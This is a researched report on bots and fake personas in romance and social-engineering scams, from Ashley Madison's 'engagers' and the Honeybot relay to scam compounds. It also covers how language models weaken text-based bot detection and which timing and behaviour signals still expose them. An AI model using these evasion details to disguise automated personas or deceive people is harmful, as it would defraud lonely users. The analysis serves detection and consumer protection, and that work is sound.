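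In *From Russia, with Love*, Epstein (2007) describes writing to an attractive woman whose profile placed her near him in California. She soon admitted that she lived in Russia. Her emails were affectionate and her English was poor, which he attributed to her background. "Ivana", as he calls her, wrote repeatedly about her mother and friends but never mentioned films, books or politics. When he commented on Vladimir Putin's latest crackdown, she didn't react. After two months he was uneasy because there had been no phone calls and she stayed vague about meeting, but he kept writing.

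In January she described a walk in a park in Nizhny Novgorod. Epstein looked up the weather and found it had been 12 °F (−11 °C) and snowing heavily. He asked her about this and got no answer. He read her next emails carefully and saw that she never answered a specific question. Finally he sent a line of random letters, signed with love, and she replied with another long letter about her mother.

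Epstein blamed himself for wanting to believe that a beautiful woman cared about him. He also credited the programmer with a clever choice of persona. A reader who expects bad English will excuse an odd or evasive reply as a language problem, much as ELIZA's role as a therapist made its ignorance of boats seem normal. Email also helped hide the bot, because a delay of a day or more between replies is normal.

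Epstein's evidence that Ivana was a program is weaker than he suggests. His test with random letters showed only that nobody was reading his emails carefully. A human operator pasting in a prepared series of love letters would have produced the same results. In Radiolab's *Talking to Machines* (2011), he described a second correspondent, whose programmer wrote to him to confess that it was a chatbot, but nobody confessed to being behind Ivana. If Ivana was a program, it could have been simpler than the gardening bot, because nothing in the letters he describes depended on what he had written.

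### Which signals survive a language model

A language model removes the signals that exposed Ivana. It would have generated a relevant reply about Putin, an explanation for the walk in the snow and a question about whether Epstein's keyboard was broken. It can also generate a new message every time, which removes the repeated text that the classifier used to detect the simulated hybrid.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, used 2,432 Twitter accounts to test how much a detector's performance falls when bots' text looks more human. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen person (0.5 is guessing). The AUC of a text-based detector fell from 0.842 to 0.785 when Katyal edited the bots' posts to contain human-like numbers of links, hashtags and mentions. It fell to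 0.466 when Katyal directly shifted the text measurements towards human values. A detector based on account history, such as the account's age and number of followers, scored 0.977 without using the posts.

The drop in the text detector's score is informative, although Katyal simulated the rewriting with simple edits rather than a language model. The score for account history probably overstates how well it works. Nearly half of the human accounts in the data had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, so many of the people were unusually easy to recognise. Operators can also buy old accounts.

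A language model may leave traces in its prose. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes traps for AI agents that attack computer systems. A trap gets the agent to write free text, and the defender compares short sequences in that text with the known patterns of different models. This can identify the version of a model even if the model never repeats a sentence. A match would not prove fraud, however, since many honest people use language models to help write their messages.

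Timing is easy to disguise within one conversation. A bot that answers when spoken to already has human-like gaps between its messages, as the responder bots did in 2007. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a chat experiment that went further. The software waited at least ten seconds before each reply, added a small random delay and then displayed the text at 40 words per minute. These delays hide a language model's instant replies but create a new pattern, because no answer starts within ten seconds and all appear at the same speed. A more careful programmer could vary both.

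Timing is harder to hide across many accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined a social network for AI agents, where posts 12 seconds apart revealed that one operation was running many accounts. The operation later switched to posting in batches less than a second apart, which was just as conspicuous. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) also treats bursts of posts and replies at short intervals as a useful sign of bots that run on language models, and uses signs of machine-written text only as supporting evidence.

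Much of the remaining evidence that a user is a bot comes from the software around the model. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested whether agents that operate a web browser can be detected by their pauses while the model computes its next step. Mouse use turned out to be a more useful signal than the pauses. The rate of mouse movements was unusual, and the agents held down the button for almost exactly the same time at every click. These signals are useful for now, but a programmer can remove them without changing the language model.

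Volume and links are more durable signs of a bot than wording, because they follow from the operator's goals. The Yahoo! bots changed their wording between August and November 2007 but kept posting links. A scam that loses most of its targets at each stage has to contact many people, and an account that writes to hundreds of strangers stands out however charming its messages are. The operator can spread the work over more accounts, but each one takes money or effort to set up. The target also has to click a link, move to another app or send a payment at some point. A language model can word that request differently every time, but the operator has to control the destination, and a service that sees many conversations can notice when they all lead to the same place. The service can now also use a language model to read whole conversations for signs of a scam.

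## Researchers' bots on social networks, 2009–2011

The Yahoo! chat measurements covered how often people replied to bots, but not how often they clicked a link or gave away personal data. Between 2009 and 2011, three groups of researchers built their own bots to find out what automated social engineering could achieve. One group used a chatbot, another used real users' conversation, and the third used no conversation.

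### A bot that found its targets but could not talk to them

In *Towards Automating Social Engineering Using Social Networking Sites* (2009), Huber, Kowalski and colleagues set out to automate a whole attack on a company, from picking out employees on Facebook to winning their trust and asking them for something.

Targets were easy to find because Facebook's default settings at the time showed a member's full profile to everyone in the same regional network. The bot joined the network for Sweden and looked for single men at five multinational companies. The search took 44 minutes per company on average and found between one and 13 matches. Facebook never blocked the bot, although a person had to solve a CAPTCHA to open its account.

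The chatbot did badly in conversation. Twenty student volunteers each befriended one of two invented people on Facebook, "Julian" or "Anna", and sent nine messages. After every three replies, they estimated the chance that a program was answering. The researchers wrote Julian's replies, while Anna's came from a chatbot based on A.L.I.C.E., a public collection of patterns and prewritten replies. The researchers had also given the chatbot each student's name, age and nationality. After three replies, the students talking to Anna put the chance that she was a program at 80% on average, and half of them were certain. The average for Julian was about 3%, and two students said that small mistakes in his spelling or grammar had convinced them he was human.

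One student asked Anna whether her profile picture showed her boyfriend, but the bot had no information about the picture. Others wrote several sentences at once, as in a letter. The bot answered each sentence separately and ran the answers together, which in one case produced a paragraph about the weather, blackberries and mobile phones. Students who had worked out that Anna was a bot told others, some through their Facebook status.

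Like the judges in Turing's test, the students were watching for a program, so Anna had a harder task than a scammer's bot would.

### Borrowing other people's conversation

A program doesn't need to write convincing replies if it can get a person to write them. Lauinger, Pankakoski and colleagues (2010), in *Honeybot, Your Man in the Middle for Automated Social Engineering*, describe a bot that did this by connecting two strangers:

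1. The program greets someone who has just joined a chat channel. Call her Alice.
2. When Alice answers, the program sends her answer to another person on the channel, Carl, as if it were its own.
3. If Carl replies, the program sends his reply to Alice. If he stays silent for three minutes, it tries someone else.
4. From then on it copies messages in both directions and changes the nicknames, so that each person sees the name they expect.

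Alice and Carl both think they are talking to whoever owns the bot's account. If Carl makes a joke, a real person responds, so the bot avoids the irrelevant answers that gave Anna away.

Honeybot can also change the messages it relays. On an English-language dating channel, it guessed users' sex from their nicknames. When both users seemed to be the same sex, it swapped words such as "gentleman" and "lady", using a dictionary of 60 terms, to make the pair appear to be a man and a woman. The median conversation lasted 317 seconds with this feature on and 112 seconds with it off.

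Honeybot sent each person at most one link, which was harmless and counted clicks. It sent the link in answer to a common question, inserted it into an ongoing conversation, or used it to replace a link that one of the two people in the conversation had sent.

The researchers ran the bot on IRC, a system of public chat channels. It spent 74 days on the English dating channel, 61 days on a French one and 14 days on an Italian channel for general chat, and started 5,123 conversations between people. For comparison, the researchers measured simpler bots on the same channels. The table shows what share of the people who saw a link clicked it.

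| How the link arrived | English dating | French dating | Italian chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed posts in the public channel | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Unrequested private message | 18.7% | 14.0% | 2.5% |
| Greeting, then a canned answer | 37.0% | 37.0% | no data |
| Honeybot, all links | 60.1% | 51.7% | 18.0% |

The rates in the rows are based on different groups of people, which makes Honeybot look better than it was. The public-post rate includes everyone online, even people away from their screens, and the private-spam rate includes everyone who received a message. Honeybot sent links only to people who were already chatting with it, and 30% of those it greeted on the English channel never answered. Excluding a similar share of silent people from the private-spam rate on that channel would raise it from 18.7% to about 27%, still less than half of Honeybot's.

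Links sent in answer to the same common questions give a fairer idea of what the relay added. On the English channel, people clicked on 56% of them when a second person was taking part and 37% when the second person stayed silent. So the borrowed conversation helped a lot, although a greeting and one canned answer were already enough for more than a third. (The researchers did not assign people to the two groups, which may have differed in other ways.)

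The paper's headline click rate of 76.1% comes from only 46 replaced links on the English channel, 35 of which people clicked. People clicked 65% of the 582 links inserted into conversations on that channel. With so few replaced links, their true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 86%, so replacing a link may not have worked any better than inserting one.

Most people on the Italian channel used a web page where private messages were easy to miss and links needed a double click, which probably explains part of the channel's low click rate. The French channel regularly warned users against clicking links in private messages, yet they clicked on more than half of the links Honeybot sent. The warning may still have stopped some people, since nobody measured the click rate without it.

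A chat server could detect a relay by looking for accounts that receive a message and send the same text to someone else moments later. Lauinger and colleagues pointed out that this would take a lot of processing and would fail if the program altered the messages or connected people on two separate services.

### Friend requests from 102 invented people

For *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 fake Facebook accounts from a single machine for eight weeks. Each account had a name and a photo and posted random quotations as status updates. The bots sent friend requests and collected data but did not chat.

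In the first phase, the bots sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen people, and 976 (19.3%) accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3% for female personas and 15.9% for male ones. Over the next six weeks, the bots sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted, and 1,921 (54.6%) of them accepted too. Among people who shared many friends with the bot, the rate reached about 80%.

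A mutual friend works like a reference. The target sees that someone they know is connected to the stranger, but can't see that this person has never met the stranger either. Still, mutual friends probably don't explain the whole jump from 19% to 55%. The second group consisted of friends of people who accept strangers, and such people may tend to befriend one another. People with many friends were also more likely to end up in the second group, and the first phase had shown that they accept strangers more readily.

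The published total is 3,055 accepted requests, but the two phases add up to 2,897. The higher figure matches an earlier draft, from which The Register's *Army of 'socialbots' steal gigabytes of Facebook user data* (2011) quoted 2,079 acceptances in the second phase. With either total, about a third of all requests succeeded.

Facebook showed friends far more than it showed strangers. Among people who accepted the bots' friend requests, the share with an email address visible to the bots rose from 2.4% to 71.8%, and the share with a visible phone number rose from 0.9% to 21.1%. The bots could also see more about nearly 1.1 million friends of these people, even though those friends had not accepted a request. Across both groups, the number of visible birth dates rose from 48,810 to 580,649, according to slides by Boshmaf and colleagues.

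A news report on MyJoyOnline said the researchers had "stolen" 46,500 email addresses. Judging by the percentages in the paper, about 28,000 of these were visible before anyone accepted a request, so the infiltration added roughly 18,000.

Anna answered every message but convinced hardly anyone. These bots never held a conversation, and still more than half of the users who shared a friend with them accepted their requests, mostly because of that connection. But accepting a friend request takes one click and has no obvious downside, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether a silent bot could persuade anyone to send money.

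People also sent the bots 331 friend requests. *Reverse Social Engineering Attacks in Online Social Networks*, a study from the same period, explains that this helps an attacker because victims are more trusting when they make the first contact. It found that attackers could prompt such contact through social networks' friend-finding features.

### Judging accounts by their behaviour and their friends

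Social networks were already looking for fake accounts in 2011. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011) describe in *Facebook Immune System* how Facebook checked 25 billion actions a day, using signals such as IP addresses, patterns in the text, spam reports and rejected friend requests. They favoured signals that were hard for attackers to change. They also considered fake accounts much less valuable to attackers than hijacked ones, partly because fakes "lack trusted connections".

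The socialbots acquired such connections within days. Boshmaf and colleagues found that Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts because users had flagged them as spam. In a pilot study, Facebook had blocked 14 of 15 accounts that neither posted updates nor befriended one another first, so even a limited imitation of social activity seems to have helped the later accounts avoid being blocked.

Facebook disputed the result. It told The Register that the bots had done unrealistically well because they used a trusted university IP address, and that its systems had caught more of them than the researchers said, but it gave no figure. The objection about the address is reasonable because Stein and colleagues had found IP addresses effective against an earlier phishing attack. The researchers' slides list "different IPs" but don't show whether any were outside the university.

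Other defences used the social graph, a map with a point for each account and a line for each friendship. Their designers assumed that fake accounts can befriend each other freely but persuade few real people to accept them, so only a few lines connect fake accounts to real ones. Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, used one such system, called SybilRank. It first assigns trust to some accounts that staff have checked. In each round, it divides every account's trust equally among that account's friends. It stops after a few rounds, so little trust reaches the fake accounts if few lines lead to them. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and treats the accounts with the lowest scores as the most suspicious.

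SybilRank detects fake accounts by spreading trust from known real accounts through friendships, so each real person who accepts a bot's friend request passes some trust to the bot. Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015) simulated this with Facebook data in *Íntegro*. As the bots gained more real friends, SybilRank's AUC fell to about 0.7, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Their own system, Íntegro, first predicts which real people are likely to have accepted a fake. An attacker can make a bot behave like an ordinary user, but has no control over how its victims behave. Íntegro then gives each friendship a weight:

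weight = the smaller of 1 and 2 × (1 − p)

where p is the higher of the two friends' predicted chances of being a victim. Accounts pass on trust in proportion to these weights. Suppose someone has 100 units of trust and ten friends. With equal weights, each friend gets 10 units. If one friend has a p of 0.95 and the others are unlikely victims, the weight of that friendship drops to 0.1 and the friend gets 100 × 0.1 / 9.1, or about 1.1 units. That leaves very little to pass on to a bot.

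The predictions used simple facts, such as how many friends people had and when they last updated their profile. They were mediocre, with an AUC of 0.70 on the Facebook data, but the final ranking's AUC stayed above 0.92 in the same simulations. On Tuenti, analysts inspected a sample of the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that 95% were fake, compared with 43% for SybilRank. Only 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's users had reported were fake, although user reports had caught the socialbots on Facebook.

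Both systems did badly when bots befriended the checked accounts directly. The Tuenti test also left out accounts less than 30 days old, because new members have few friends and would have looked suspicious. *Friend or Faux* (2020) addresses this gap with an algorithm tested partly on Facebook data. The algorithm assesses a new account by who receives its friend requests and how they respond. It gives more weight to people whom fakes tend to choose or who respond differently to fakes. By then, Facebook's view of fake accounts had changed too. In *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge*, Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020) write that fake accounts need to connect with real users before they can cause harm.

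Facebook could also look for accounts that acted together. The longer version of the Íntegro study, by Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2016), reports that a system called SynchroTrap found more than two million fakes there by grouping accounts with similar actions. It relied on fakes often acting at about the same time from a limited set of IP addresses.

### Experimenting on people without consent

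Lauinger and colleagues did not ask for consent, because people who know about a study are likely to be more cautious, and they did not inform participants afterwards. Their institution had no ethics board, so they consulted its legal department. To limit harm, they chose channels where people were largely anonymous and blocked the exchange of contact details. They argued that everyone who replied had accepted talking to a stranger, but nobody had agreed to let a program rewrite their messages. The paper's list of risks does not mention that a man on a dating channel might well object to learning that the woman he flirted with was another man.

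Boshmaf and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board. They argued that realistic experiments with minimal risk are the only reliable way to find out whether an attack is feasible. That argument is harder to defend in the case of friends of friends, whose data the bots could read because of someone else's decision. Cluley, in *Socialbot Network finds it easy to harvest data from Facebook users*, pointed out that Facebook's terms banned fake profiles and required consent for collecting users' information. Facebook called the research unethical, according to MyJoyOnline.

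The researchers said they had encrypted and anonymised all the data and completely deleted it after their analysis. However, the Íntegro team used public profiles, collected in early 2011, of people who had received requests from fake accounts. The team looked up the same people again in June 2013. Perhaps the deletion covered only private data, but the researchers did not mention that exception in their original statement.

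Huber and colleagues had also wanted to test their bot on people who did not know about it. They approached three Swedish universities but could not get ethical approval, so they used volunteers for the chat test, as the 2025 test of a language model later did. Using volunteers solved the problem of consent but put the students on their guard. In *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2017) proposed guidelines for field experiments with bots, where consent is often difficult to obtain and deception is part of the design.

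Researchers can also study the problem through records of real attacks. In *The Ethics of Social Honeypots*, Dittrich (2012) relayed a Microsoft researcher's point that Facebook had a data service for researchers that could make deception unnecessary when studying malicious bots. The work with Tuenti supports this idea, because the researchers could see from its records which users had accepted requests from existing fake accounts and did not have to create any. But Tuenti granted access under a non-disclosure agreement, which prevented them from publishing even the exact size of the network they analysed. Researchers who depend on a company for data are also less free to test its claims about its defences, as the socialbot experiment did without asking Facebook.

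## Automated fake profiles on dating sites: Ashley Madison and its successors

Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook wanted bots off their services, even if they often failed to remove them, but Avid Life Media ran its own bots on Ashley Madison, its Canadian dating site for people looking for an affair. The evidence is unusually direct because a hacker group called the Impact Team broke into the company's systems in the summer of 2015 and published member records, internal emails and source code. In December 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued the company, by then renamed Ruby, over its fake profiles and poor security.

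### Charging for the reply

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), anyone could create a profile, search the site and receive "winks" for free, but sending a message or starting a chat cost money. BGR, citing an article by the journalist Annalee Newitz, reports that credits came in packages of $60 to $290. A message from a fake profile to a man without credits could therefore earn the site money, because he had to buy credits to reply.

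As a hypothetical example, suppose a bot writes to 10,000 men and 1% of them buy the cheapest package, at $60, to reply. The site takes in $6,000 before anyone has had a conversation. A romance-baiting syndicate needs weeks of messages between the first reply and the first payment. On Ashley Madison, men had to pay to reply, so a persona only had to be interesting for a message or two.

The usual warning sign, a stranger asking for money, was also missing. The man paid the site its normal price, and the charge looked the same whether a woman or a program had written to him. Newitz reported in Gizmodo that the developers had also exempted the bots from the site's spam sweeps.

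### How the engagers worked

Staff called the fake profiles "angels" and the programs that wrote messages under their names "engagers". The first angel, Sensuous Kitten, was created in 2002. Her profile mentioned trouble with her computer and asked men to send a message, according to a passage from Newitz that Fabius Maximus (2015) quotes.

Employees produced the profiles in bulk. The FTC alleged that they took photos and other details from real members who had been inactive for at least a year. For the launch in Japan, a manager gathered more than 10,000 lines of text from English-language profiles and hired translators, most of whom guessed what the work was for. Staff also checked the profiles. In an email printed in Gizmodo's *The Fembots Of Ashley Madison*, an employee told a profile builder not to reuse photos in different states, because members travelled and might spot the duplicates.

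The engagers were very simple. They picked their opening line at random from a list of 29 that Newitz found in the source code. Six were just "hi", with or without a capital letter, so about one chat in five would have started that way if every entry was equally likely. Others asked whether the man was busy or what had brought him there. The developers varied the start times so that the bots would not all appear at once, and they wanted a chat bot for every state or province that had non-paying men. If a man answered, the bot had a few longer lines, such as an offer to meet if they got on. Newitz couldn't tell whether it had more lines, but thought it would then urge him to buy credits.

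Once a man had paid, the engagers stopped answering him. A company analyst wrote in an internal email, which Fabius Maximus quotes from Newitz's reporting, that men who had bought credits sent custom messages to an average of 16 to 18 women, each with about a 35% chance of being an engager. So about six of the profiles a man wrote to would never reply. The analyst called this reasonable because at least the bot would not lead the man on indefinitely.

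Christopher Russell, a bar owner in Maryland, paid $100 for 1,000 credits. He told Kushner (*Scammers and Spammers*, 2016) that women who had approached him did not write back, and that he had assumed they had lost interest. People on dating sites often stop answering, so silence didn't expose the bots.

Ashley Madison sold men a "guaranteed affair", promising a refund if they met nobody within three months. A special bot service chatted with these men, urged them to spend credits and then passed them to an "affiliate". Newitz thought the affiliate was probably an outside company that supplied a real person to chat with, or possibly an escort service. An engineer had also mocked up a system that would pay real women 5% of the profit from a man if they engaged him within 20 to 30 minutes of his buying credits, but the company doesn't appear to have used it.

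The refund was hard to get. Light (2016), in *The Rise of Speculative Devices*, lists the conditions. Every month for three months, the customer had to message at least 18 new people, send five virtual gifts and chat for an hour. At the prices Light recorded, this used up at least 750 of the 1,000 credits in the package. (Light's own total is 630, which seems to count the hour of chat for only one of the three months.)

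### A misread database

Newitz's first article on the leak wrongly said that at most about 12,000 of the 5.5 million female profiles belonged to women who were active on the site. The estimate relied on three database columns of dates, which Newitz took to show when each member had last checked messages or chatted. Millions of men had a date in these columns, but hardly any women did.

Software developer Jake Perkowski and an anonymous Gizmodo reader then pointed Newitz to the parts of the source code that filled in the columns. The dates recorded when a bot had last contacted each member. The code referred to 550 data tables, but the hackers had released four, none of which showed what human members did. Newitz published a correction within about a week, but Uproxx's *Ashley Madison's Army Of Fembots Pulled In 80 Percent Of New Business* later repeated the figure of 12,000.

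The number of active women is still unknown. In 2016 the company's new management said men outnumbered women five to one, according to Fortune (2016). This matches the FTC's count of 15.8 million male and 3.2 million female profiles in the United States, but that count includes abandoned profiles.

The columns in the leaked database are good evidence about the bots if they are read correctly. The database marked 70,572 accounts as bots, only 43 of them male. They had sent mail to about 20 million of the 31 million men and opened chats with about 11 million. Light gives the first figure as 20,269,675 messages, but it counts men, because each column holds only the date of the latest contact. The number of messages cannot be calculated from these tables, but it must have been much higher, since the code allowed bots to contact some members every few minutes.

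The FTC counted 28,417 fake profiles in 2014, all but three of them female. That is far fewer than in the leaked database, which may have kept profiles that the company had retired. The FTC did not explain the difference.

### What the bots earned

According to company emails, the bots led to 80% of first purchases. Uproxx reported that 59% of the men who bought credits did so after a bot contacted them, and another 21% wanted to write to a fake profile they thought was real. Only 19% paid after contact with a real woman. These shares don't show how many men would have paid anyway, perhaps to write to a real woman.

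Canada provides a better test. Gizmodo's *One Chart That Shows How Much Money Ashley Madison Made Using Bots* reproduces a company chart from 2012. The company switched the engagers off in Canada in early 2011, and both its revenue and the share of visitors who became customers fell sharply. When it switched them back on 14 months later, revenue rose from about $60,000 to $110,500 a month. If nothing else changed, the bots accounted for about 46% of the higher figure.

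The Canadian figure is a share of all revenue, not of first purchases, so it doesn't contradict the 80%, and it comes closer to measuring the bots' effect. But it covers only one market, with no comparison group, and the company may have changed its advertising at the same time. Andrew Conru, the founder of a rival site, told Kushner that bots could probably double his company's revenue. His guess is close to the Canadian result, but he was accusing competitors of using bots, so he had a reason to make them sound lucrative.

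### Spam bots on Tinder and Kik

Spammers who don't own a dating service can't charge for replies on it, so they have to send people to another site. In the mid-2010s, a typical bot on Tinder or the messaging app Kik had an attractive photo and sent a greeting, a few lines of flirting and a link to a webcam or adult dating site. Like the Yahoo! chat bots, it could earn its operator a commission for sending visitors there. Tinder or Kik could block links to that site, whereas Ashley Madison's engagers didn't rely on an outside site.

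Tinder lets two people chat only after each has approved the other's profile. A bot can approve everyone, so it matches with every man who likes its photo. The interest then seems mutual to the man, who has made part of the first move himself. Satnam Narang of the security company Symantec told Kushner that the majority of matches were "often bots". Tinder declined to comment, and Kushner's article gives no count to support this.

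### What the settlements changed

The FTC brought its first case against fake dating profiles of this kind in October 2014. JDI Dating, a British company with 18 dating sites, had sent new members messages from invented people it called "virtual cupids". The company paid $616,000 to settle the case, which also covered automatic renewals. The law firm Kelley Drye (2015) summarises the settlement as a ban on using fake, computer-generated profiles to trick people into paying for membership.

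JDI kept using invented profiles. Kushner later found a homepage notice on one of its sites saying that the site ran fictitious "Fantasy Cupids" and that messages with them would not lead to a meeting. This was an improvement because visitors could find out before paying, though it only helped those who read the notice.

Ashley Madison also disclosed its fake profiles, but in terms and conditions of more than 10,000 words that never used the word "bot". The company admitted there that the profiles were "NOT conspicuously identified as such". In its welcome message, it told new members that thousands of women in their city were looking for an affair. The FTC charged the company with deception despite the disclosure.

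The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) set a judgment of $8.75 million against Ruby but required it to pay only $828,500. Thirteen states and the District of Columbia shared another $828,500. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Owner of Ashley Madison Enters Settlement*, the full settlement was $17.5 million, and the authorities suspended the rest because Ruby had shown that it could not pay.

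Ruby actually paid $1,657,000, equal to about 13 days of Ashley Madison's US revenue for 2015 and less than the $2.4 million that Americans had paid for the site's "Full Delete" option. According to the FTC, that option often left buyers' data on the company's systems for up to a year. Ruby neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The order bans Ruby from misleading US users about whether it uses fake profiles and how many real women are on its sites, but it does not ban fake profiles. Ruby also has to report changes in its business for 20 years, which makes it riskier to quietly resume the practice.

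The company had already stopped using engagers when the FTC sued. According to the FTC's complaint, it stopped using them in the United States in August 2014, almost a year before the hack. The company told Reuters that it had ended them everywhere by late 2015. However, an Ernst & Young audit it commissioned found that bots had still reached some paying Americans until then, according to IBTimes UK's *Ashley Madison parent company Avid Life Media facing 'fembot' investigation*.

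Light's experience raises some doubt about the later date as well. After the hack, he opened an account for research, hid the profile and wrote in it that he was a gay man who did not want to meet anyone. In just over three months he received 75 automatic messages encouraging him to contact women. He attributed them to bots, but an automatic advertisement for a real woman's profile would have looked the same to him.

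### Social Discovery Group, 2026

In July 2026 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an investigation of Social Discovery Group, a Malta-based company whose dating sites include AmoLatina, Dating.com and DateMyAge. Paying users said that people with no romantic interest in them had kept them talking for months or years.

One of them, Maria, a divorced woman in Cyprus, joined a sister site in 2023 and then moved to AmoLatina, where a credit cost between 40 and 80 cents. A minute of chat took one credit, an email took ten ($4 to $8), and opening or sending a video took 15. For nearly two years Maria wrote to "Dan", who called her his soulmate and sent videos in which he used her name, but never agreed to a live call. She spent $61,141 on him and two later suitors, enough for about 15,000 emails at the lowest price. In Australia, a woman called Melanie spent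 $136,000 in seven months.

These sites charged users throughout the relationship. Ashley Madison's engagers went silent after prompting a purchase, whereas Dan made the site more money the longer Maria believed in him. The site had no financial reason to help the two meet, because couples who have each other's phone numbers stop buying credits.

Maria kept writing for two years, which a list of 29 greetings could not have sustained. AmoLatina's "free users" did not pay, but its published policy required them to spend at least eight hours a week online and to answer at least 60% of emails within 72 hours and 60% of chats within ten minutes. It also required video calls twice a month with people on their contact list, yet none of the women ICIJ interviewed ever had a live one.

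There is good evidence that the person in the photos was not always the one writing. A Colombian model told ICIJ that a recruiter had paid her the equivalent of $83 for her first profile photos and that other people did all the chatting. A man calling himself Robert Wilson said he had earned $400 a month overseeing operators who worked from scripts. The Russian news outlet Verstka described a firm in Georgia called Web Flex, whose staff wrote to users of Dating.com in shifts and could choose from up to 300 profiles at a time. Other companies sold the operators software with canned replies and an autopilot that chatted while they were away. In 2026, Anthropic described a network of dating apps on which a language model played the characters.

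The clearest case involves Dana, a woman in South Carolina who spent at least $25,000 on a correspondent called Patti. Dana created a second profile under another name, and Patti began courting it in exactly the same way. This was a better test than Epstein's line of random letters because it showed that Patti was using the same routine on different people, but it could not show whether a person or a program was writing. After Dana complained, Dating.com first told her that Patti was using the site, then wrote that Patti had told the company she was not managing the account herself.

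Social Discovery Group denies running fake profiles. It told ICIJ that it does not pay models or free users, that every profile must belong to the person who operates it, and that it bans bots, chat software and third-party operators. It acknowledged hiring outside marketing firms to find free users, help them join and translate for them, but said these firms may not write on users' behalf or pay them. It said Wilson had been an outside contractor, that it had cut ties with him over misconduct, and that he had threatened a disinformation campaign when it refused to pay him more. It said it had hired a firm to investigate Web Flex, had suspended payments to the affiliate involved, and had removed more than 30,000 accounts suspected of fraud in 2025.

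The company also said that all three of Maria's suitors, including Dan, had passed its identity checks. Those checks do not cover a user's occupation, location or intentions, so a profile with an accurate "verified" badge could still be false about nearly everything Maria wanted to know.

ICIJ sought out people with complaints, so its interviews can't show how common such experiences are. They also don't prove that the company's managers ordered or knew about the deception. But the quotas and prices are undisputed, and they reward the company and its partners for keeping a conversation going, whether or not it is sincere. The company says its rules on communication protect users from scams. This is partly true, since fraudsters often try to move a target off a dating site, but the rules also kept Maria paying for every message.

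The two FTC settlements involved companies that had made the fake profiles themselves. The order against Ruby defines an engager profile as an account created by an employee or agent and not used by an actual customer. That order does not bind Social Discovery Group, and a similar case against it would be harder to prove. Its free users are real people, at least officially, and outside firms recruit them, so a regulator would have to show that those firms or users were acting as the company's agents. Melanie made that argument when she sued. The companies behind Dating.com settled with her confidentially, and she told ICIJ that she got all her money back. AmoLatina offered Maria 1,500 euros, which she refused.

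Public enforcement had made little progress by July 2026. Malta's consumer authority was still assessing whether to open a formal investigation, and a US racketeering lawsuit against a related company had gone to arbitration. The US House of Representatives had passed a bill requiring dating services to warn anyone who had been in contact with a profile the service later removed for fraud, but the bill was held up in the Senate. It would help people targeted by outside scammers, but it relies on the dating service to recognise the fraud, so Maria would have received no warning about Dan as long as AmoLatina considered him genuine.

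## Romance-scam compounds and their use of language models

AmoLatina charged Maria for every message, whereas a romance-baiting syndicate messages its target for weeks before it takes any money. In the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, the people writing those messages often cannot leave.

The most detailed account of this work comes from interviews by Gressel and colleagues. Between 2022 and 2025, they spoke to 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people with other roles, including team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. They also interviewed five victims from a Chinese support group. To protect the interviewees, they took notes during and just after each conversation instead of recording it, so nobody can check the notes against what people said. Two researchers independently sorted a shared part of the notes into themes, and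 their agreement was high (0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the reading of the notes is fairly reliable.

### How a compound divides the work

A compound resembles an office park, with several scam companies operating inside. Its managers supply workspace, dormitories and food, and arrange protection from the local authorities. Some compounds are purpose-built, and others are converted casinos or apartment blocks. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

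The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing figures confirmed by personnel department employees. About 260 people, or 87% of the staff, contacted targets and built their trust. The other 40 or so handled extraction, strategy, money laundering and technology. The paper's abstract applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but one division is limited evidence for so broad a claim.

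The contact staff set up profiles using identity documents bought for $70 to $100 each. They look for targets who have money, reply quickly and show signs of loneliness. They then move promising targets to an encrypted app, where the dating site or social network can no longer monitor the conversation. One survivor described persuading targets to delete their dating apps as proof that they wanted a serious relationship. The actual reason was that the scammers' dating accounts were about to change.

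During the trust stage, operators learn the target's routine and gradually bring up investing as something the persona happens to be good at. Video calls are rare, but one team of men who posed as soldiers kept a laptop with face-swapping software so that several of them could appear as the same soldier.

When a target agrees to invest, the operator hands the account to senior staff, who introduce the fake platform. One interviewee said a copy of the platform costs a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The platform displays invented profits and often lets the victim withdraw a small sum of real money early on. If the victim tries to withdraw money later, the scammers demand made-up fees or freeze the victim's account. Victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

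One of the five victims refused to invest for a long time and told the scammer it was risky. He used her objections to build the relationship, praising her caution, apologising for making her uncomfortable and asking her to help manage his account instead.

The handover also limits what the interviews can show. One worker said she did not know how the company took the money, because she passed the account to another team once the relationship was stable. Most interviewees held junior jobs like hers, so the study is much stronger on courtship than on theft. (The main text says that all 145 insiders described the handover, while the appendix counts 127. Either number is enough to establish that it was standard practice.)

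### Forced labour

Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan interviewed for Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), had expected a customer service job in Bangkok. He said men abducted him at the airport and took him to KK Park, a guarded complex in Myanmar, where he worked in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers. He had to keep at least ten conversations going and persuade two American estate agents a day to deposit money. Bosses beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons. He got out in April 2025, after Thailand cut the compound's electricity.

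Reuters could not verify every detail of his account, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among the Kenyans freed that year. About a dozen other forced labourers had told Reuters similar stories.

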